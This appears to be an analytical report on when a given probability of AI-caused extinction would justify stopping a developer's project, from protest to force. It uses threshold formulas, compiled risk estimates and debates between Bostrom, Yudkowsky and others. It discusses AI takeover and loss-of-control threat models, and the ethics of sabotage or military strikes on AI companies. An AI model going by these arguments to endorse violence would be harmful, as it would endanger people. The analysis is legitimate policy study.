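# When does a small chance of catastrophe justify stopping an AI project against its developer's will?

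## What is being asked, and what counts as non-cooperative intervention?

Some AI researchers believe that the systems their field is trying to build could cause human extinction. Few call this certain; more often they give a probability, such as one or ten percent, and development continues. This raises a question of both ethics and security policy: how large must the chance be before outsiders may stop a project that its developer wants to finish, and by what means? People asked similar questions about unfinished nuclear weapons programmes and advanced nanotechnology (hypothetical machinery that would build things atom by atom) before they asked them about AI.

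In the pure form of the problem, the people who run a company believe there is a ten percent chance that their project will kill everyone, and carry on. A case from September 2026 comes close. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two leading AI companies, resigned and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), then said publicly that he shared the concern. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than ten percent, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Coxon says the company carries on because its staff believe no one else will act responsibly. The real case is a little weaker than the pure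 one, because the figure is Hubinger's own and not Anthropic's, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out, and he rates the risk from today's models as low.

In this report, a catastrophe is human extinction or an irreversible loss of comparable size. The developer is the company, state or group that runs the project. The risk on completion is the probability that the project causes a catastrophe if the developer finishes it.

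### Two thresholds

Suppose everyone agrees that completing the project carries a ten percent risk of catastrophe. Even if that means the developer should not continue, most of the problem is deciding whether someone should stop them, and by what means.

Whether the developer does wrong by proceeding depends on the benefits it expects, whether the people at risk have had any say, and what would happen if it held back. Whether an outsider would be right to stop the project also depends on how much harm the outsider's method does, how likely it is to work, and what happens afterwards. The threshold probability of an intervention is the lowest risk of catastrophe from completing the project that would justify that intervention. It is usually higher than the risk at which proceeding becomes wrong. For example, a driver who has had slightly too much to drink does wrong by driving, and a friend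 may hide the keys or the police may pull the car over, but hardly anyone thinks a passer-by may ram the car off the road.

A regulator may also be right to halt a project even though the developer does nothing wrong by continuing it. This can happen when the developer has good evidence that the project is safe, but the regulator knows of a flaw that the developer could not have found.

Reactions to Paul Christiano show how easily people confuse the two thresholds. Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could still reduce that risk. After Christiano gave a talk in November, Wilkins (2026) asked in *OpenAI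 Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* why people who truly believe such things are not "ripping the wires out of the walls". Wilkins has a point that the belief ought to change what a person does. But someone can think an industry is running an unacceptable risk and still believe that sabotage would be wrong, or would fail, and that a seat on the board is a better use of his time.

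Anthropic's reasoning, as Coxon describes it, bears on both thresholds because it assumes that another project would take the place of one that stopped. If a less careful rival would finish the same work anyway, a careful company may reduce the danger by staying in the race, and outsiders who stopped only that company would achieve little. The argument is only as good as its factual premise, which some insiders doubt. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies could stop unilaterally and exaggerate how far they face a pure coordination problem, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on a Czech technology site. In the same article, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly lowers the risk. That belief gives Nanda a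 reason to keep his job but doesn't show that the project should continue, since safety work inside a company can be worth doing even if the company ought to stop.

### The range of responses

The mildest response is to cooperate with the developer by advising it, testing its models at its invitation, or sitting on its board, as Christiano does. The developer agrees to all of this, so it is relevant here only as the alternative an outsider should have considered first.

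Refusing to help, as Coxon did by resigning and as an investor does by not investing, is a borderline case of non-cooperative intervention. A person who withholds labour or money is only declining to contribute, and the developer has no claim on either. But if enough people with scarce skills leave, the project slows down against the developer's will.

Non-cooperative intervention is action to slow or stop a project without the developer's agreement. The mildest form is public opposition, such as protest, campaigning and open accusation. Lawsuits and regulation go further because they can bind the developer, though under rules it can contest. A compulsory halt, in which a state orders a developer on its own territory to stop, goes further still. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a much milder step than a halt that the United States took in June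 2026, an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive limited who could use finished models but did not restrict building new ones.

A government cannot simply order a developer in another country to stop. It can impose sanctions, which also hurt people who have no part in the project, or go further and use force, from sabotage to military attack. States may claim some authority to use force, but private individuals who use it on their own judgement have no such authority, and theirs is the most disputed case.

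Each of these responses may have its own threshold probability. A mistaken open letter causes its signatories some embarrassment, so a very small risk could be enough to justify one. A mistaken air strike kills people and could start a war, so the threshold for one may be much higher. Anyone who claims that a ten percent risk justifies intervention therefore needs to specify which intervention they mean.

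The threshold for an intervention depends on more than its severity. Any intervention can backfire and increase the danger, for example if a frightened developer hurries or goes into hiding. A mild measure that is very likely to backfire may need a stronger justification than a harsher one that works. The threshold for a harsh measure also depends on what other measures are available. If a regulator is able and willing to order a project to halt, it is hard to see how any risk from completing it, however high, would justify blowing up the building.

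### How one person can say both "ten percent" and "one percent"

The overall risk, as distinct from the risk on completion, is the probability of catastrophe from any source, whether or not this project is completed. People who quote a percentage often don't say which of the two risks they mean or what period it covers.

Suppose a government adviser believes that a project has a ten percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it is completed, and only a ten percent chance of being completed this year. The chance that it causes a catastrophe this year is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one percent. She could honestly tell a journalist that the risk is either ten percent or one percent. If the developer gets ahead of schedule, her one percent estimate will rise towards ten, even though she has learned nothing new about how dangerous the finished system would be.

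She can also reach one percent another way. Suppose the developer is certain to finish unless someone stops it, and that if someone does, there is a 90 percent chance that a rival completes an equally dangerous project instead. Ignoring all other dangers, the overall risk is ten percent without the intervention and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, or nine percent, with it, so stopping the developer reduces the risk by one percentage point. If the rival is less careful and its project carries a 12 percent risk, the overall risk after the intervention is 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.108, or 10.8 percent, which is higher than if no one had stopped the first developer.

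These two versions of "one percent" call for different responses. In the first, the danger is real but may not arrive this year, so there may be time to wait and learn more. In the second, the danger may be imminent, but stopping one developer does little to reduce it, so the adviser should look for a way to restrain the rivals too. Expected-value reasoning weighs the change in overall risk against the downsides of acting.

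These percentages are subjective probabilities, or best guesses given the evidence at hand, because there is no record of past extinctions from which to measure a frequency. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defends acting on such guesses with the example of the first atomic test. Some people at the time worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as a risk to humanity's survival because people can only act on the best estimate they have at the time.

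### What people estimated in 2026

Estimates by named people come mostly from posts, talks and interviews, and the press often repeats them without the conditions attached to them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects several of the best-known estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, a paper from October 2026, is more careful about the assumptions behind each figure. The business site Inc. Russia reports the numbers Christiano gave in September.

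| Who | Estimate | Of what, and by when | On what condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | none given | Outlook India |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome, no date | none given | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | 10–20% | "doom", no date | none given | Axios |
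| Elon Musk, head of xAI | about 20% | "doom", no date | none given | Axios |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | human extinction, no date | none given | SMARTmania |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | human extinction, no date | none given | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (second-hand) | human extinction within three years | no regulation and no coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
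| Paul Christiano, September | 4% and 15% | catastrophic loss of control within one year and within three | none given | Inc. Russia |
| Paul Christiano, November | about 50% | AI takeover, no date | developers build as fast and as easily as they can | Wilkins |
| Paul Christiano, November | about 20% | misalignment ends normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | none given | Wilkins |

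Christiano's rows are the most instructive because he gave all of these estimates within about two months. Only the even-odds estimate is conditional on reckless speed. The jump from four to twenty percent over one year may partly reflect a change of mind, but the November event is also broader, since it includes disruption short of a permanent loss of control. It is hard to tell from the outside how much each contributes to the difference.

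The most extreme estimates are very far apart. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a founder of modern machine learning, considers it much less likely than nuclear war, according to Axios. Hinton himself says that anyone who gives such figures is making a wild guess. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Franzen (2026) argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people would have comparably powerful AI on their side. He worries far more about humans using AI against other humans. His first reason assumes that intelligence brings good values, which people who work on alignment do not take for granted.

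Surveys reduce the dependence on a few outspoken people. The research group AI Impacts has polled authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, summarises the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Asked for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, researchers gave a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent, and 51 percent of them gave at least 10 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the 2023 round. However, only about a tenth of the people invited replied, and AI Impacts suspects that staff of the frontier companies are under-represented.

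The same survey hints that the researchers do not treat a ten percent chance as an automatic reason to stop. AI Impacts asked them which pace of global AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. A faster pace was chosen by 34 percent, the current one by 29 percent and a slower one by 34 percent. If half the field sees a ten percent chance of disaster and only a third wants to slow down, quite a few researchers seem to think the risk is large but the work should continue at its present speed or faster.

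In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts a narrower question, which was how likely AI is to directly cause the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median expert puts this at 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures fall to 0.08, 1 and 2 percent. The 1 percent and 10 percent estimates therefore come from the same forecast and differ only by date. For a disaster on that scale from any cause, which is closer to overall risk, the panel gave a 15 percent chance by 2100, again assuming rapid progress.

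The AI systems that make forecasts for the Automatic AI Risks Outlook give lower numbers. According to Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, they put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave much higher numbers, judging 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to turn out catastrophic by 2030 under business as usual. But that study's definition of "catastrophic" includes a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, which are events thousands of times smaller than the ones at issue here.

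A threshold probability applies to the risk if a particular project is completed, but almost nobody in these surveys or interviews estimates that. Their estimates are about AI as a whole, usually by some date. Christiano comes nearest, because he describes what would happen if a certain kind of project succeeded. In another passage of his September statement, quoted in Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he expects that people would permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and that most people could die as a result. That is far more alarming than his four percent estimate for the coming year.

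Another problem with unconditional estimates is that they already allow for the chance that somebody steps in. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expected early disasters to prompt protective rules before deaths reached a tenth of the population. A forecaster who trusts governments to halt dangerous projects will reasonably report a low risk. If a government then cites that low figure as its reason for halting nothing, the figure no longer holds, because it depended on governments halting dangerous projects. Williams instead estimates the risk on the condition that no one regulates or slows down. That framing is more useful to a government deciding whether to act, even if one doubts his 70 percent figure.

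### Bostrom's case for force as a last resort

A short passage in Bostrom's 2002 paper is an early and explicit defence of using force against an unwilling developer. He imagines that a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a device that can make almost any structure to atomic precision. With an assembler, it is much easier to build self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere than to build any defence against them. Most of the underlying research is public, so other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Bostrom is confident that somebody would eventually release one of the destructive machines.

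He expects most nations to accept temporary limits and close monitoring. Those that refuse should face persuasion and pressure and, if these fail, force or the threat of it. He recognises that this violates national sovereignty but holds that the need to prevent humanity's destruction overrides the objection. He also argues that a state that goes ahead without adequate regulation commits an act of aggression even if it has attacked no one, because it endangers the rest of the world more than if it had fired several nuclear missiles in random directions. In his view, the force should be no greater than needed to reduce the threat to an acceptable level, and compensation may be due to the country's people, many of whom bear little or no blame. He rejects waiting for a visible demonstration of the danger because the demonstration might itself destroy humanity.

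Bostrom calls such action "preemptive". Many writers on war would call it "preventive", because they reserve "pre-emptive" for force against an imminent threat, and nobody in his example is about to release anything. He does not apply the argument to AI projects. He lists badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could die out, but recommends developing superintelligence early because it could help with the other dangers.

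Bostrom defends a strike where a failure to act would "with high probability" lead to existential catastrophe, and that probability condition is the one that matters most here. Neither ten percent nor one percent is a high probability in the ordinary sense. But he presents high probability as enough to justify force, without claiming that it is necessary. Other parts of the paper suggest a lower threshold. The comparison with stray missiles seems to hold at much smaller risks, since a one percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, plausibly more than several missiles fired at random would cause on a planet that is mostly ocean. His rule of thumb, to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential disaster, sets no minimum probability. Taken literally, it would favour any intervention that lowers the overall risk even slightly, although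 Bostrom grants that there are other moral aims and that the rule is not absolute. He leaves open what a state may do about a developer whose project has a ten percent chance of causing existential catastrophe.

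## What threshold does expected-value reasoning give?

Expected-value reasoning means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each option and choosing the option with the highest total. To find the threshold probability for intervening, an outsider has to estimate how likely the completed project is to cause a catastrophe, whether the developer would finish if left alone, whether the intervention would stop the project, and what would happen afterwards.

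| Symbol | Meaning | Invented figure for the example below |
|---|---|---|
| c | chance that the developer completes the project if nobody intervenes | 0.5 |
| p | risk on completion | 1% or 10% |
| s | chance that the intervention stops the project | 0.4 |
| r | chance of replacement by an equally dangerous project, once this one has stopped | 0.9 |
| β | proportional rise in risk from backfire | 0 or 0.05 |
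| L | loss if the catastrophe happens | 8 billion lives |
| K | all other costs of the intervention, in the same unit as L | left open |

If nobody intervenes, the project causes a catastrophe with probability c·p. An intervention removes that danger only if it stops the project (probability s) and no replacement follows (probability 1−r), so on average it takes away a share s(1−r) of the danger. Backfire adds back a share β. The fall in overall risk is therefore about

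c·p·[s(1−r) − β].

It is only "about" this much because the two effects overlap a little: a developer that the threat of a halt has made more reckless may still be stopped. Multiplying by L gives the expected loss averted, and the intervention is worth its costs if that exceeds K. Solving for p gives the threshold probability:

K / (c·L·[s(1−r) − β]).

The formula gives a threshold only if the bracket is positive. If it is zero or negative, the intervention leaves the danger unchanged or makes it worse.

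### A government considers a halt

Suppose a government is considering ordering a developer on its territory to stop. The figures in the table are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. The order has only a 40 percent chance of working, because the developer might win in court or move abroad. If it works, there is a 90 percent chance that someone else finishes an equally dangerous project.

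Without backfire, the bracket is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the halt removes four percent of the danger. If the risk on completion is one percent, the halt saves 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.04 × 8 billion = 1.6 million expected lives, before subtracting K. If the risk is ten percent, it saves 16 million. These are averages over very unequal outcomes. At one percent risk, the halt has a 1 in 5,000 chance of saving everyone, and otherwise it prevents no catastrophe.

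K covers the halt's other harms, such as lost jobs and investment, delayed medicines, and injuries to people when the state enforces the order. With these figures, each additional harm equivalent to 1.6 million deaths raises the threshold probability by one percentage point. If K were equivalent to 400,000 deaths, the threshold would be 0.25%, and a 1% risk would be more than enough to justify the halt.

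Suppose the developer hears about the order in advance, hurries and skips some of its safety tests, which raises the danger by five percent, so β = 0.05. The bracket becomes 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01. The halt now adds 400,000 expected deaths if the risk is one percent and 4 million if it is ten percent. No risk on completion is high enough to justify the halt, and a higher risk strengthens the case against it, because the five percent increase then applies to a larger danger.

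The risk of backfire matters even if a government thinks it unlikely. A one in five chance of raising the danger by a quarter has the same effect on the calculation as a certain rise of five percent. When the bracket is a small difference between two uncertain numbers, much of the debate over whether to intervene should be about those numbers rather than p.

Some kinds of backfire don't grow with p, however. Suppose that enforcing the halt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a war that wiped out humanity, no matter how risky the AI project was. With the first set of figures, the risk on completion would have to be above 0.0001 / (0.5 × 0.04) = 0.5 percent to offset the risk of war alone. A high p can therefore justify the intervention, which is impossible when backfire is proportional to p and outweighs the benefit.

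### Yudkowsky's puppies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that superintelligence would kill everyone, makes a version of this point without algebra in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He asks how sure a parent must be that a child has terminal cancer before starting to kill puppies. He answers that no degree of certainty is enough, because "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer". He is replying to people who claim that anyone who really believed in a high risk of extinction would have to approve of violence against AI companies.

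In this report's terms, Yudkowsky argues that the bracket is zero or negative for any attack on a single company or person. Most of his evidence is that others would continue the work. He thinks Google would replace Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, if Hassabis tried to close it, and that if Google gave up AI research altogether, its researchers would go to other companies. The chipmaker Nvidia would still sell every chip it could produce. If the person about to make the next discovery died, someone else would make a similar one a few months later. He adds that violence makes a movement lose the sympathy of the public and politicians, which is a form of backfire if the movement needs that sympathy to pass a law.

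The logic is sound. If the bracket is zero, certainty about the danger changes nothing, and people who infer "you should attack" from "you believe p is high" have skipped s, r and β. But whether the bracket is zero is a factual question, and the analogy makes it look more settled than it is, because an AI company has some connection to AI and puppies have none to cancer. A reader made this objection in the discussion below the essay and suggested that a closer comparison would be someone who attacks smokers or nuclear power plants to fight cancer. Those targets have at least some connection with the disease, real or imagined, so the attacker has a theory that can be refuted.

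Even with a 90 percent chance of replacement, stopping the project in the government example was worth 1.6 million expected lives at a one percent risk. Yudkowsky himself allows for some effect, saying that shutting down five percent of AI research would leave everyone dead "after slightly more time". He regards the extra time as nearly worthless because he is almost certain that any superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Another reader replied that if Google's lab closed while it was in the lead, the world might gain months to pass global legislation or make progress on alignment.

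That reply is stronger for someone who puts the risk at ten percent and thinks safety research is making progress. If the months gained made the replacement a fifth less dangerous than the original, the share of danger removed in the government example would rise from 0.04 to 0.4 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.112, nearly three times as much. (The discussion of closeness to completion covers other benefits of delay.) If the replacement were a fifth more dangerous, like the rival with a 12 percent risk in the earlier example, the share would be 0.4 × (1 − 0.9 × 1.2) = −0.032, meaning that stopping the project would increase the danger.

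The evidence that violence backfires is weaker than Yudkowsky suggests. He cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often, but several readers asked which statistics he meant. One of them, who had reviewed the research on protest, was 80 percent confident that violent protests don't work but only 40 percent confident that they make things worse. The evidence doesn't show that individual attacks have zero benefit, but Yudkowsky is probably right about them, mainly because others would take over the work, making the benefit so small that even a modest backfire would cancel it.

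His argument also doesn't count against all intervention, and he doesn't intend it to. It depends on other developers replacing any that are stopped, and a measure that binds every developer at once leaves far less room for that. This is why he favours an international ban backed by states over private violence, though there are moral as well as practical reasons for the distinction. The argument doesn't settle whether an attack that did work would be permissible.

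### More ways for a halt to go wrong

Stopping a project can fail to reduce the overall risk for reasons other than replacement by a rival company. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) lists more than a dozen ways a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could have bad effects. It helps to sort them by the term of the calculation they affect.

Stopping a project may push the work underground, or to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. If a pause exempts national security, the work may move to the military, where there would be less public oversight and perhaps less competent work on alignment. Under an international agreement, some parties may cheat and continue in secret.

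Efforts to pause AI may also backfire in the stricter sense of increasing the risk they were meant to reduce. A campaign for a pause may draw attention to the strategic importance of AI and make states compete harder. If researchers stop training large models but chips and algorithms keep improving, developers may advance very suddenly when the pause ends, and society will have had less experience with weaker systems. A pause that comes too early may look pointless in hindsight and make people less willing to accept one later, when it would do more good. Supporters of AI may also unite in opposition and marginalize safety researchers.

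The rest mostly belong in K. A halt may cause a recession, produce paperwork instead of safety, or become a permanent ban that nobody intended. Bostrom also fears that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. Totalitarianism might be an ordinary cost, but a global regime that could never be removed would itself be a catastrophe.

Bostrom calls these possibilities "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities for them. A long list of ways to fail doesn't show that β is large, because each may be very unlikely. He also mentions effects in the other direction, such as that even a failed campaign for a pause might lead to more funding for safety work, as a compromise that developers find easier to accept.

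### Why a positive result is not enough

So far the calculation has compared intervening with doing nothing. That overstates the case for intervening, because a government usually has other options and should compare intervention with the best of them.

Suppose the government could instead try to negotiate an inspection scheme that all the leading developers would join. The figures for this example are also invented. The scheme is less likely than a halt to stop this particular project, so s = 0.15. But it also covers the rivals, so the chance of replacement is only r = 0.5. With no backfire, the bracket is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, almost twice the figure for the halt.

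| Option | Share of danger removed | Expected lives saved at 1% | Expected lives saved at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt one developer, no backfire | 0.04 | 1.6 million | 16 million |
| Halt one developer, β = 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.4 million | −4 million |
| Halt one developer, rival a fifth more dangerous | −0.032 | −1.3 million | −12.8 million |
| Negotiated inspections | 0.075 | 3 million | 30 million |
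| Halt all leading developers (r = 0.3, β = 0.05) | 0.23 | 9.2 million | 92 million |

If the negotiated scheme also costs less, the single-developer halt is the worse option at every value of p, even though it would save millions of expected lives compared with doing nothing. An official who reported only the first row would draw the wrong conclusion from a correct calculation.

Halting all the leading developers saves more expected lives than the scheme does, but presumably has much greater downsides. To choose between them, the government should weigh the extra danger the wider halt removes against its extra downsides. The wider halt removes an extra 0.155 of the danger. If its extra downsides are as bad as 31 million deaths, the threshold probability is 31 million / (0.5 × 8 billion × 0.155) = 5 percent. The government should therefore negotiate if the risk is one percent and order the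 wider halt if it is ten percent.

A credible threat of a halt may make developers more willing to negotiate, but failed negotiations may warn them that a halt is coming. Another peaceful option, from Bostrom's comparison of three kinds of pause, is for the leading developer to use some of its lead to take extra precautions. He finds this relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But the leads he has in mind are a few months long, which may not be enough, and outsiders can only ask for such a pause. A government moratorium can last longer, and an international prohibition can also address the risk that another project replaces the halted one, but in his view each brings a greater danger that the halt outlasts its usefulness.

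### Future generations and the vanishing threshold

In the examples, L was the 8 billion people now alive. Extinction would also prevent future people from existing. If their lives count too, the loss could be vastly greater. Philosophers who accept this often conclude that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than almost anything else. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. That requires the future to be worth at least 10¹⁶ lives. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* cites an estimate of 10⁵² possible future people.

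If the other harms of a single-developer halt without backfire are as bad as 16 million deaths, its threshold probability is ten percent when only people now alive are counted. The threshold drops to eight in a hundred million if L is 10¹⁶ lives, and to 8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ if L is 10⁵² lives. At that last threshold, almost any suspicion of danger would justify halting this project or any other. Many philosophers take this as a reason to doubt that tiny probabilities should have so much influence.

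Even for someone who accepts tiny probabilities, a larger L makes the ordinary losses from a halt insignificant, but it doesn't make the risk of backfire insignificant. If the halt raises the overall risk even slightly, a large enough L makes its expected value hugely negative. In the earlier example, where enforcement had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity in a war, the threshold never falls below half a percent, however many future people one counts, because the war would also prevent those people from ever living. So someone who cares greatly about future generations should still be cautious about force. She should worry less than others about what people now alive would lose from an intervention, and far more about whether it lowers the overall risk.

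### Thorstad's challenge

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions the size of L. He argues that people who believe humanity is in great danger should put less value on reducing that danger, not more. Harris, who summarised the paper, traces its basic model to earlier work by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth the same amount, v, and that the risk of extinction is the same in every century. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is about 5v when the risk is 20 percent per century, and about 50v when it is 2 percent. Halving only this century's risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points in the first case and one in the second, so the gain is 0.5v in both (0.10 × 5v and 0.01 × 50v). Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only v,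 the value of one century.

In the threshold formula, L therefore depends on the dangers humanity will face later. With roughly 10 billion lives per century and a later risk of 20 percent per century, L is about 50 billion lives, about six times the figure in the government example. The threshold for the halt that led to 16 million deaths would fall from ten percent to about 1.6 percent. A project with a two percent risk would then be above the threshold, but this drop is much smaller than the fall to a tiny fraction of a percent.

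Thorstad tests whether other assumptions bring back the astronomical figures. An action that eliminated all risk forever would do so, but he finds it very unlikely that anyone today could keep the risk extremely low for millions of years. If each century is better than the last, reducing the risk is worth more, but if the later risk is high, humanity will probably not survive until the best centuries. The "time of perils" hypothesis does bring the figures back. It holds that humanity has to get through a relatively short dangerous period and will then be very safe for a very long time. Thorstad considers three arguments for it: people will become wiser, richer societies will spend more on safety, and settlements on other planets will protect the species. He finds none of them convincing. Settling other planets, for instance, would do little against engineered diseases or misaligned AI. He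 concludes that reducing the risk of extinction may still be valuable, "but perhaps not astronomically so".

In a later paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) gives more reasons to lower the estimate. He says writers often treat reducing risk over the whole future as if it were as easy as reducing it over one century. They also leave out the other dangers that would remain, and assume too much about how large future populations will be.

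Thorstad's argument has an obvious gap when applied to AI. Many people who believe in a time of perils expect AI to end it, since a well-designed superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers and from worse AI systems. A reader of Harris's summary complained that leaving this out amounts to attacking a straw man. Thorstad had acknowledged this limit in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), where he aimed his doubts at arguments for the hypothesis "which do not appeal to AI". His challenge is serious for anybody who just multiplies by 10⁵², but it doesn't refute somebody with a worked-out account of how AI would make the future safe.

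On that account, however, permanently stopping AI would also be a huge loss if AI is what would make humanity safe for millions of years. The same assumption increases both the harm of a catastrophe and the benefit of completing the project successfully.

### What a safe AI would be worth

The formula has so far put the lost benefits of AI into K along with everything else. They may be too large to leave there. Let B be what people gain if the developer completes the project safely. Preventing completion avoids an expected loss of p·L but gives up an expected gain of (1−p)·B. If the intervention has no other costs and doesn't backfire, it is worthwhile only when

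p > B / (L + B).

The threshold doesn't depend on the chance that the project would be completed, that the halt would succeed, or that a rival would replace the project. A halt that usually fails, or that a rival soon makes up for, leaves most of both the danger and the benefits in place.

Bostrom's 2026 paper contains the best-known calculation of this kind. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and illness, and he thinks a superintelligence on our side could prevent most of these deaths. The 1.6 million expected lives saved by the government's halt equal less than ten days of deaths at that rate, though a death at ninety loses fewer years of life than a death at twenty. For most of the paper he takes a person-affecting view, which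 counts only the interests of people who already exist.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. L is then 40 years per person and B is 1,360, so the threshold is 1,360 / 1,400, or 97 percent. If the chance of catastrophe is lower than that, launching superintelligence at once gives people a longer expected life than never launching it.

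This threshold depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If success adds only 20 years, the threshold falls to 33 percent, according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. But by the same arithmetic, a ten percent risk breaks even if success adds about four and a half years to the average life, and a one percent risk if it adds about five months. Someone who counts only the expected life-years of people now alive can therefore accept either risk without believing in near-immortality.

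Bostrom also considers people who value each further year three percent less than the one before. At that discount rate, centuries of extra life lose most of their weight, and the threshold falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the threshold rises to about 72 percent. People may also be reluctant to gamble with the years they already have. Bostrom notes that few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, but the moderate risk aversion in his models changes the results only a little.

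All of these thresholds are for stopping superintelligence forever, which most interventions don't do. A delay gives up much less. In Bostrom's basic timing model, ordinary deaths continue during the delay while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe on completion. His formula implies a minimum risk at which any delay is worthwhile, assuming the delay is certain to work and has no side effects. That threshold is about 19 percent if safety research removes ten percent of the remaining risk each year. If it removes half each year, the threshold falls to about 3.4 percent, and a project with a ten percent risk should wait about a year and a half. A one percent risk doesn't justify any delay in either case. Discounting and other refinements shift these numbers, but on this view the case for delaying a project with a ten percent risk depends heavily on how fast safety research reduces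 that risk.

Bostrom does not present any of this as a policy. He points out that nobody can directly set the date of superintelligence, and that attempts to delay it may go wrong in the ways he lists. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to move quickly until the system is technically possible and then perhaps pause briefly before launching it fully.

### Häggström's objections

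Decker goes further than Bostrom in a blog essay, *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He describes extinction as a reshuffling of deaths that were going to happen anyway. If the choice is between giving up AI entirely and building it at a substantial risk of extinction, he thinks people should build it. In his view, people who don't exist lose nothing, and the dead have nothing left to regret. But if death doesn't harm the person who dies, it is hard to see why using AI to postpone it would be such a large benefit.

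The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Bostrom's paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence* is dangerous. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations, which Bostrom did much to make philosophers take seriously. The paper openly acknowledges this omission, but Häggström calls that a "motte-and-bailey" tactic. He argues that readers will take away the bold claim that the world should hurry, and that when anyone objects, Bostrom can retreat to the modest claim that he was only working out the implications of one moral view. Bostrom's answer, in a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, is that he would not endorse this person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more complex view and is worth analysing separately.

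Bostrom is entitled to study one view at a time, but including the future generations he leaves out would change the result, since L appears in every threshold above. If extinction costs a thousand years of human life for every year that the living would lose, L becomes 40,000 years per person, and the 97 percent threshold drops to about 3 percent, unless the future benefits of AI grow in the same way.

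Häggström also doubts the model's assumption about what ordinary people want. He expects that most people would reject even a one percent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to a thousand. Decker believes that people would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Neither offers a survey, and both may be right if the risk people would accept is below one percent. Häggström's stronger objection is that people care about more than their own future well-being. Many care about their grandchildren's grandchildren or about humanity continuing at all, but Bostrom's section on concern for others covers only people now alive.

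Häggström's remaining objection is that Bostrom does not discuss consent. Häggström would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. No value of B can replace that agreement, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation would probably help. The formula has no term for consent, and whether risking people's lives without their consent makes a developer liable to defensive harm is a question about rights.

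### Counting the future on both sides

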